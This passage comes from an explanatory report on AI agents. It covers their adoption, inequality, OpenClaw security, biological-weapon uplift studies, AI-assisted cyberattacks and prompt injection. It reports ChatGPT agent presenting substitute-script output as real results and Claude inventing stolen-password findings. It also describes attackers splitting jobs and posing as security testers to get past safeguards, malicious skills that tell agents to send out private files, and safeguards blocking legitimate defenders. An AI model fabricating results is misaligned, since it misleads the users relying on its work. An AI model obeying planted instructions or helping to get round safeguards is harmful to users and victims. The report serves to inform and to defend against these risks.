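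The few people who use agents can use them heavily. Codex had under 1% of individual users but generated 16.5% of their output. People have also started to ask for bigger jobs. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An AI classifier estimated these times from the requests of a small sample of users who had let OpenAI train on their data. The figures describe what people asked for, and Codex may have failed at many of those jobs.

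All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. Their finding that almost no individual users had adopted Codex is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe.

### Who adopts agents, and what for?

The largest study of a general-purpose agent, *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), covers Comet, Perplexity's browser. It analyses records from desktop users between 9 July and 22 October 2025. It measures adoption across the whole population of millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries. It also sorts a random sample of 100,000 Comet users by occupation, and classifies every agent request from a separate random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent.

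People in digital technology made up 28% of those who adopted the agent and made 30% of the requests. Together with people in academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship, they accounted for more than 70% of both adopters and requests. Adoption was higher in countries with higher incomes and more years of schooling.

People who got Comet on the first day were twice as likely to use the agent as those who joined in October, and they made nine times as many requests. Some of that gap may be because the first group had 15 weeks to make requests and the October group had three.

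Personal purposes accounted for 55% of the requests, work for 30% and education for 16%. The most common topic was productivity (36%), followed by learning (21%), media (16%) and shopping (10%). The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%. Perplexity opened Comet to university students a month before opening it to everyone, which may have raised that figure.

Five of the study's six authors worked for Perplexity, and people who install a new AI browser are not typical of the public. The study is good evidence about early adopters but weak evidence about who will use agents once they come with products people already have. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) reports that the link with national income also appears in studies of ChatGPT and Claude, but cautions that nearly all such research covers US platforms. Agents could therefore be popular in China without appearing in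 this research.

Perplexity published a second study in 2026, on its more autonomous agent, Computer. Johnston and colleagues summarise the study as finding that, on matched tasks, Computer did more of the work than Perplexity's search product, finished sooner and led people to attempt a wider range of tasks. PPC Land's *Perplexity co authored the study that praises its own AI agents* notes that three of the study's four authors were Perplexity employees. The study also compares a newer paid product with an older free one.

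### Will agents widen the gaps between people?

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that people can be unequal in whether they have an agent they can use, how good it is, and how many they can run. ChatGPT's plans already differ in all three ways. Free users don't get Dots, and their chat runs on a weaker model than Plus subscribers' chat. Only Pro subscribers get the GPT-6 Pro model, which can run several agents at once on parts of a task.

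Sharp and colleagues give two reasons to expect agents to differ from the better tools that richer people have always had. A person who directs many agents resembles an employer with a large workforce more than someone with a faster computer. Agents may also deal with each other directly. If an electricity company has a better agent than its customer, it may negotiate a tariff that leaves the customer paying more. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early studies in which weaker agents predictably lost out in such negotiations.

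The opposing case is that agents could reduce existing inequality. Wealthy people already have accountants, lawyers and assistants, while everyone else fills in their own forms, so a $20 agent adds much more for someone without staff. Sharp and colleagues also suggest that agents could find benefits people are entitled to, complete the applications, compare prices and warn about deceptive offers. Small companies could take on work that used to need many employees.

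Research on earlier AI tools offers some support for this. Several of the tools helped inexperienced workers more than experienced ones. But those workers were using AI to assist with their own jobs, so the result may not carry over to agents that do the whole job.

The benefit of a cheap agent depends largely on whether the task is competitive. An agent that helps someone claim a tax refund is a clear gain if it gets the claim right, because the refund is worth the same even if a neighbour has a better agent. In an auction, a negotiation or a rush for the last free room, the result depends on how one agent compares with another, so a cheap agent could leave its user no better off than before. Many everyday errands aren't competitive, so cheap agents could well have an equalising effect at first. That effect would weaken as more companies and landlords used their own agents to deal with these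 users.

Two problems could offset even the simple gains. People who can't afford a lawyer are likely to rely more on an agent's legal advice, and so to suffer more when the advice is wrong or the service goes down. If public offices redesign their services around agents, people without one could end up worse off than they are today.

Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger. Sharp and colleagues call for data on agent use by income and for tests that pit free agents against premium ones. They also discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that every citizen should be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, through a public service or a subsidy.

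### Agents without a supervising provider

A provider can refuse a request, suspend an account, or fix a fault for all its users at once. It can't do this when people download an open-weight model and run it themselves. The developer may have trained the model to refuse some requests, but users can retrain it, and the developer can't take back downloaded copies. Country limits, age limits and subscription tiers also become much less effective.

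Open-weight models replace old barriers with new ones. Sharp and colleagues point out that users of these models have to supply their own computing power and engineering skill, and that organisations with money have more of both. A small business may find a closed model with a $20 subscription far easier to use than a free model that needs its own server.

Open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones. Researchers can measure this lag as the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's earlier score. Safeguards on a closed model therefore delay access to its abilities rather than prevent it permanently. The lag may differ between skills, such as mathematics and hacking. The lag between models is also a poor measure of the gap between agents, which depends on their browsers, connectors and computing power as well as their models. Sharp and colleagues do not quantify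 that gap.

OpenClaw is the best-known agent that people run themselves. It is open-source software that a user installs on their own computer or server, gives access to accounts and files, and connects to a model of their choice. If that model is closed, its developer can still refuse requests, but no company supervises the agent as a whole.

OpenClaw spread quickly, and many people set it up badly. By August 2026, when the paper *ASTELD* came out, outside reports had counted about 500,000 OpenClaw installations that were reachable from the internet. More than 30,000 of these had serious security risks, and on more than 15,000, an attacker could have used a known flaw to run commands on the machine. Within five months of OpenClaw becoming popular, public trackers had listed over 100 security advisories for it. The installation counts don't show how many machines attackers broke into. They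 also don't measure the number of users, because they leave out installations that can't be reached from the internet.

Users can extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills, which they share on a site named ClawHub. A skill contains written instructions for the agent, so a malicious one can tell the agent to read private files and send them to a stranger. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that ClawHub hosted more than 5,700 skills by May and that investigators had recorded 335 malicious ones, many with professional documentation and harmless names.

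The true number of malicious skills is uncertain because the scanners that look for them rarely flag the same ones. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a study by Koc and colleagues in which three scanners checked 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, over 80% were flagged by only one and just 0.69% by all three. Some of the skills flagged by only one scanner were probably harmless, and some malicious skills probably passed all three. A user without technical training is unlikely to do better by reading a skill's description.

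Even careful users can unknowingly install malicious software. In early 2026 an attacker stole the publishing credentials for Axios, a widely used web software package, and released a malicious version that reached OpenClaw installations. The owners had to discover the problem and repair their machines themselves.

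## Do bundled agents make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop?

Bundled agents probably make the research and computer work behind a biological weapon easier. No public study shows that they enable a beginner to produce one, and there is less evidence on chemical weapons. In the largest laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, AI gave beginners little help. Models have improved since then, and in September 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

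Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI increases a person's ability to do something, compared with the other means available to them. If an AI gives someone instructions that an ordinary web search would have turned up, it has provided little uplift, however dangerous the instructions are.

### Capability thresholds

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they test models for dangerous abilities and how they will respond. In these frameworks, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company has committed to extra safeguards. The threshold is based on what the model could do for an attacker without any safeguards. A company can still release a model that has crossed a threshold if it considers its safeguards good enough.

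OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats biological and chemical weapons as one of three areas of risk. A model counts as "High" in this area, one level below "Critical", if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm with a known threat.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the work of the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. A beginner copying a known weapon can draw on published science, but someone developing a new one has to work out things that nobody has published.

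Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, the older version was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the new version, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, so its judgements from before and after the change may not be comparable.

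### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High"

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, was the first product that OpenAI classified as High for biological risk. Fortune (2025) reported that this meant the model could give novices meaningful assistance, but OpenAI had said that it had no definitive evidence of such help and that the classification was a precaution.

OpenAI applied the High safeguards before it had proof that they were necessary. It reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each new model was only slightly better than the last, so small improvements could add up to a dangerous one without any single test result clearly showing that a model had crossed the threshold.

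Most of the tests of ChatGPT agent measured knowledge, covering planning, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and the unwritten know-how that scientists usually pick up from colleagues. On 350 questions about virus experiments that had gone wrong, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, though all beat the average human score of 40%. On questions about errors in published procedures, it scored higher than the other OpenAI models but below the median PhD scientist.

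SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, came closer to showing what bundling adds with a test of ten questions chosen because they required a thorough literature search, with answers found in a single publication or spread across several. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On hard questions where searching was less useful, the agent did no better than o3. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the agent improved on the kind of question where a research tool would be expected to help.

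The agent also made a serious mistake in SecureBio's tests. It could not install a biological design program, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as real results from the program. A trained biologist might have caught this, but a beginner probably would not have.

OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. The experts expected it to be most useful to graduate students and researchers who had laboratory experience, because it could cut days of reading to minutes. They thought less experienced users would still need practical skills and critical judgement. Some of its errors could have set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

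A separate study tested people with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. They took one quiz with search engines and other ordinary resources, and another with ChatGPT agent. The average score on one topic was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it, and on the other 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so a modest one could have gone unnoticed. The participants also used the agent with safeguards in place, so the result doesn't show how much it could have helped without them.

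OpenAI focused these tests on biology because it considered biological threats potentially more severe. It also used the results as an indicator for chemical weapons, so little direct evidence supports applying the "High" label to them.

### The safeguards

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed practical instructions on dual-use topics, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. When biosafety specialists tried to get forbidden information out of the trained model, it responded safely to 87.9% of their prompts in a test set. OpenAI relied on other safeguards to stop the rest.

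Two automated monitors checked everything OpenAI's agent handled, including the user's messages, the tool calls and the final answer. A fast classifier picked out text about biology and passed it to a slower reasoning model, which decided whether the user could see the agent's response. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the reasoning model caught about 84% of the dangerous content. About 35% of its alarms were false, so the system would sometimes have blocked legitimate biologists. OpenAI planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version.

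In the last layer, automated systems and human experts looked for account holders who were trying to create a biological threat, and OpenAI could ban them or, in extreme cases, notify the police. The company expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questions. A long project gives reviewers more chances to notice it, but an attacker can make detection harder by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests or spreading it over several accounts.

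The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found seven attacks that defeated early versions of these safeguards across many requests. OpenAI fixed all seven but acknowledged that others might remain. *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. NTI also asked how quickly the company could detect an attacker and step in. That speed matters more when an agent can keep working unattended.

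OpenAI has since made its models harder to manipulate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model behind Dots refused a high share of adversarial prompts, including biological ones. Half of the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used to train the model, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise them. OpenAI also trained it to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. (Astra's "Critical" rating applies to cybersecurity, a separate category.)

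Company safeguards can't protect against open-weight models that people run on their own machines. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that RAND, a US research organisation, recommends combining limits on AI access with screening of orders for materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. Governments and suppliers can apply some of these controls whichever model an attacker uses. The same article describes a new AI Biosecurity Lab in the UK, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

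### What an agent could add

Much of the information an attacker would want is already public, but it is scattered across papers written for specialists. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, sees a "stark qualitative difference" between receiving all of it in one answer and searching for the pieces alone. Deep research tools were built for this kind of search. A bundled agent can also analyse what it finds with specialist software and keep working for days without the user having to know the next step.

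SecureBio's virologists found that ChatGPT agent let them combine background reading, experimental design and practical advice in one request more effectively than earlier models did. The agent also gave more accurate citations, which made obscure publications easier to find.

Agents are already good at some of the computer work in biology. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) compared them with human experts on three tasks that required both biology and programming, and every agent tested beat the median expert on all three. In three follow-up experiments, a laboratory robot successfully carried out instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high. The agents did best where they could use published knowledge and worse where they had to reason about something new, which would make them more useful for copying a known weapon than for inventing one.

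The claim that agents can persist through a long project has weaker support, because they still fail at most long computer tasks and often don't check their own work. An expert can correct an agent's mistakes along the way, but a beginner may follow a wrong instruction for weeks before an experiment fails, and then not know which step was wrong.

### The laboratory trial

Even someone with a perfect plan has to carry out experiments. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the microbiologist Michael Imperiale points out that making a virus is harder than the theory suggests. The article adds that a textbook alone can't teach someone why an experiment failed or how to fix the next one. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work. On this view, the main obstacles are hands-on skill and access to supplies, and an agent that only works through a computer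 does little to remove them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested the part about skill. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off.

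The participants worked in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had to complete five tasks that together resembled part of the process of making a virus. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, one or two more in either group would have changed the comparison considerably.

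To get a more sensitive estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They expressed uplift as a ratio:

Uplift = success rate with AI / success rate with the internet alone

A ratio of 1 means AI makes no difference. The researchers estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have raised the success rate by about 40%, but the data also fit a reduction of about a quarter or a success rate more than two and a half times as high. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. They added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

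People with AI also got further before they failed. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On the core task that most people completed, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos can show movements that text can only describe.

The trial does not rule out that AI helped. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out part of the supposed bottleneck, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would face those obstacles, but could also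 have more than eight weeks.

Digital tasks gave a very different result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The contrast supports the view that physical work limits how much AI can help beginners. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. Half of Hong and colleagues' participants came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory techniques, so the trial doesn't show how much AI would help someone with more practical training.

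### Was missing skill really the problem?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation for the trial's result. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Some participants may therefore have failed because they followed bad instructions. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

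This makes the trial less reassuring. Hands-on skill improves slowly, whereas a company can release a more accurate model every few months. But a model that gives better advice on the same questions won't necessarily help people succeed in the lab, and nobody has yet repeated the trial with the newer models.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is a poor defence. Hong and colleagues' results partly support this, because more than half of the participants without AI completed a task that experts had expected beginners to find difficult. But fewer than one in ten participants in either group completed all three core tasks. Mak contributed to both SecureBio articles, so they are not independent.

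At least one trial has tested 2026 models, but it involved no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which novices wrote a plan for a hypothetical biological threat with help from Reflection's model, Beam, or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offered novices material uplift. The study can't support a conclusion that firm, because it had few participants, one extreme result and no statistically significant finding. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

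Trials of this kind take too long to keep up with new models. One of the Hong trial's co-authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. The trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results came out in February 2026, the companies were selling newer models.

Even a clear increase in laboratory success would not translate directly into more attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an opinion about a hypothetical finding, and a fivefold uplift would be well above the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for the 2025 models.

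### What developers say about their 2026 models

Anthropic now makes a stronger claim than OpenAI did in July 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. It restricted direct access to the model to vetted users, and released the related Claude Fable 5.1 more widely with biological safeguards. Two months earlier, it had also treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2.

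In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR found that Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons relied mostly on the model's failure to show expert-level ideas, strategic judgement and well-calibrated technical advice in sessions with human testers. These sessions can reveal weaknesses that a quiz would miss, but they depend on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities, and outsiders can't easily repeat them.

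OpenAI has extended the High label beyond agents, so the label no longer indicates that a product has an agent's tools. Three weeks after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI applied it to GPT-5's reasoning model, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence. In August 2026, it treated updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in biology and chemistry when it introduced them for everyday chats, including for free users.

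### Better tools or better models?

No published study appears to separate the effect of an agent's tools from the effect of a better model. The Hong trial compared AI with no AI, and its authors warn against using the result to estimate the effect of extra tools. SecureBio's comparison of ChatGPT agent with o3 changed the model and the tools together. OpenAI reported "some uplift from browsing" in its test of unwritten know-how, but the test was multiple-choice and taken by the AI alone, so it doesn't show how much browsing would help a person.

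A direct test would randomly assign novices to use a plain chatbot, a bundled agent built on the same model, or only the internet. The difference in results between the first two groups would show what the agent's tools add.

*DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a test of biological design on computers, shows that the question is difficult to answer even without human participants. The models' designs became riskier once the models had tools and several rounds to use them. But a model has to decide how to use each result, so the paper attributes the increase to the combination of model, tools and repeated rounds. It proposes, as future work, giving the same tool results to a conventional search program to show how much of the increase requires a language model.

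## Do bundled agents make cyberattacks and fraud easier?

Agents have already made some cyberattacks and frauds easier, mainly by letting one or two people do work that used to take a team. Most of the documented attackers used coding agents, especially Anthropic's Claude Code, rather than assistants such as Dots or Muse. But bundled agents also include the part that helped these attackers most, a model that can run code and react to the result. It is less clear how much agents help complete beginners, or how well they work against actively defended networks.

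### Why an agent helps an intruder more than a chatbot

An intruder trying to break into a computer system looks for a weakness, tries to exploit it, often fails, and adjusts the next attempt based on what went wrong. A chatbot can write the code for one attempt, but a person has to run it and report the result. An agent runs the code and reads the error message itself, so it can keep trying while the person does something else. In one example from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the agent worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and its human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

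The same loop helps attackers avoid detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage group whose agents checked whether security products recognised its malware. If any did, the agents changed the malware and retested it until it was no longer recognised.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had misused Claude Code, but people who used only the chat interface had similar risk scores. The score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. This finding seems to count against the idea that agents are more dangerous than chatbots, but the score doesn't measure how fast attackers worked or how many victims they could handle at once, where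 an agent should help most.

### Experts and novices

An agent mainly saves time for an expert, who already knows how to break into a network. It gives a novice new skills, but, as in biology, the novice may not notice when the agent is wrong.

There is some evidence that AI helps attackers with little skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reports that a criminal with only basic coding skills sold AI-written ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay). Guru and colleagues found that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. More low- and mid-skilled people were using Claude inside networks they had already entered, not just to prepare attacks.

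Better detection by Anthropic may explain part of that rise. The accounts also have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence of uplift than a trial would be.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and published its findings in November.

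The attackers had built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude Code. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work. It searched for weaknesses, wrote and ran the code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. People chose the targets and decided when to move from searching to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take.

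The 80–90% figure makes the operation sound more automatic than it was, because it seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people did this work and that it was the hardest part. He estimated that without AI, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten.

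Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It reported finding passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

Outside researchers raised several doubts:

- Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other organisations could use to look for the attackers. He added that the techniques were standard ones that defenders could already detect. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately.
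- Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had really sped up, compared with ordinary hacking tools, and how often people had to step in.
- Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose developer could watch them. She suggested that they may have wanted to be seen.
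- According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt". Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could.

These objections mostly concern how new the campaign was and how much the agent did alone, not whether it happened. Anthropic benefits from a reputation for powerful models and careful monitoring, so its 80–90% estimate needs outside confirmation. Its admission that Claude invented results is easier to believe because it makes the product look worse.

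### Intrusions and fraud since then

Anthropic's 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier to reach its customers. In about 34 hours, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In other break-ins, the attackers gave the agent a general goal and often didn't understand the system it was attacking.

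Another group included two computing undergraduates in China. Their agents searched for flaws in security products around the clock, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network devices in a month. The students weren't beginners; one had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use someone's AI account. Anthropic's records therefore showed the activity under the names of innocent customers.

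This activist and another attacker also used publicly available attack frameworks such as PentAGI. GTG-1002 needed skilled people to build its framework, but others can now download much of the same software. That should help less skilled attackers more than experts.

People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from stolen data. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. The attacks relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and devices without security updates, so ordinary precautions still help.

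Fraud often requires long conversations with many people, which AI can conduct cheaply. A company in China used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in that time. Users paid for more matches and messages, and the company hired real people to reassure them on video calls.

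Claude acted mainly as a chatbot in this scheme, so the case provides little evidence about the extra risk from browser control or code execution. Another group came closer to using an agent's full range of tools. It attacked websites with AI agents and used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and get them through identity checks. Anthropic does not say how many accounts the group opened.

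### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether agents can carry out a long attack without help. Its simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

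| Model | Attempts | Full completions | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 6 | Not given in the text |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | Not given in the text |

Ten attempts are too few to precisely measure the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

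The simulated networks were much easier to attack than a well-defended company's network. The agent started with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to gain. Nobody was watching for attacks, there were few defensive tools, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against better-defended ones.

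The absence of defenders matters because agents can easily repeat attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an agent has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). On a defended network, the first failure could alert staff, who might then lock the intruder out.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the capability threshold above "High". It was the first model to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

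- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's published evidence is mainly about finding and exploiting flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

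These results are serious, but they cover far fewer systems than the "many" in OpenAI's definition, so the Critical rating depends partly on OpenAI's judgement about how widely Astra's skills would apply.

OpenAI released Astra with two levels of access. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version can do defensive work such as checking code for security problems, but refuses advanced tasks such as creating exploits. OpenAI first gave the advanced abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

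In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers to catch requests the model fails to refuse, as it does for biological requests.

### Does restricting access help?

Restricted access gives defenders a chance to find and repair flaws before attackers can use the same model. There is some evidence that restrictions work. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on its Mythos and Fable models in its 2026 investigation, although it may have missed some. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get into an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

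Limits on cyber tools hinder defenders who don't have approval. To show that a flaw is dangerous, a security tester may have to write the same exploit an attacker would. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledges that its limits will block some legitimate defensive work. Its monitors may also interrupt long tasks that have nothing to do with security. Large security companies will probably find it easier to get approval than volunteers who maintain free software or a small hospital's IT staff. Anthropic has a similar verification programme for defenders, so this problem isn't limited to OpenAI.

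Critics can also object that open-weight models will offer the same abilities within months. Developers are trying to close the gap. According to Anthropic, before the Chinese company Zhipu released its open-weight model GLM 5.3, it tried to copy the cyber skills of leading American models by training on their answers. It gave up on Fable because of its safeguards, then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model, both of which it considered less protected. Strict safeguards on one model are less useful if a similar model is easier to copy.

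How much a delay helps depends on how fast AI models' cyber skills improve. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. If open-weight models were nine months behind, they would handle tasks only about a quarter as long as the best closed models could. But they would reach Mythos Preview's April 2026 level by January 2027. Small organisations with weak defences would then face attackers whom no provider could cut off.

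That is a reason to approve defenders quickly, not to give everyone full access now. Nine months is enough time to fix many flaws, but only if the people responsible for the software can use the best models to find them.

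## Can an attacker turn an agent against its user?

Yes, security researchers have repeatedly hijacked agents by planting instructions in the web pages, emails and documents that the agents read. In this attack, called prompt injection, the victim's own agent acts for the attacker using the victim's accounts, whereas in the break-ins and frauds described so far, the attackers ran the agents themselves. The newest models resist most prompt injections in tests, but nobody can guarantee that they will resist the next one.

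### How a web page can pose as the user

A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. In the Leeds booking, that text included the user's request, notes from memory, three quotes and the venues' web pages. The software can label each part, but the labels are also text, and nothing forces the model to follow them. If one venue's email contained an instruction to forward the rest of the mailbox, the model might act on it as if the user had typed it.

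The software developer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but that they can't reliably tell whose instructions they are following. He named attacks that exploit this weakness "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands where a website expects data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for commands.

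The user is the victim of a prompt injection and may have done nothing riskier than ask for a summary. This differs from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The malicious OpenClaw skills described earlier also work through hostile text, but the user has to install them first.

Security specialists have long called a similar problem the "confused deputy". A deputy is a program that acts for someone else but has its own permissions. In the standard example, a user who isn't allowed to change a company's billing records tells a compiler, a program that translates code, to save its output to the billing file. The compiler is allowed to write to that file, so it overwrites the records. The attacker doesn't need permission because the program already has it. A bundled agent is a deputy with access to a mailbox, a browser and perhaps a means of payment,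 and it takes instructions in plain language.

### Three conditions for stealing data

According to Willison, an attacker can steal a user's data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
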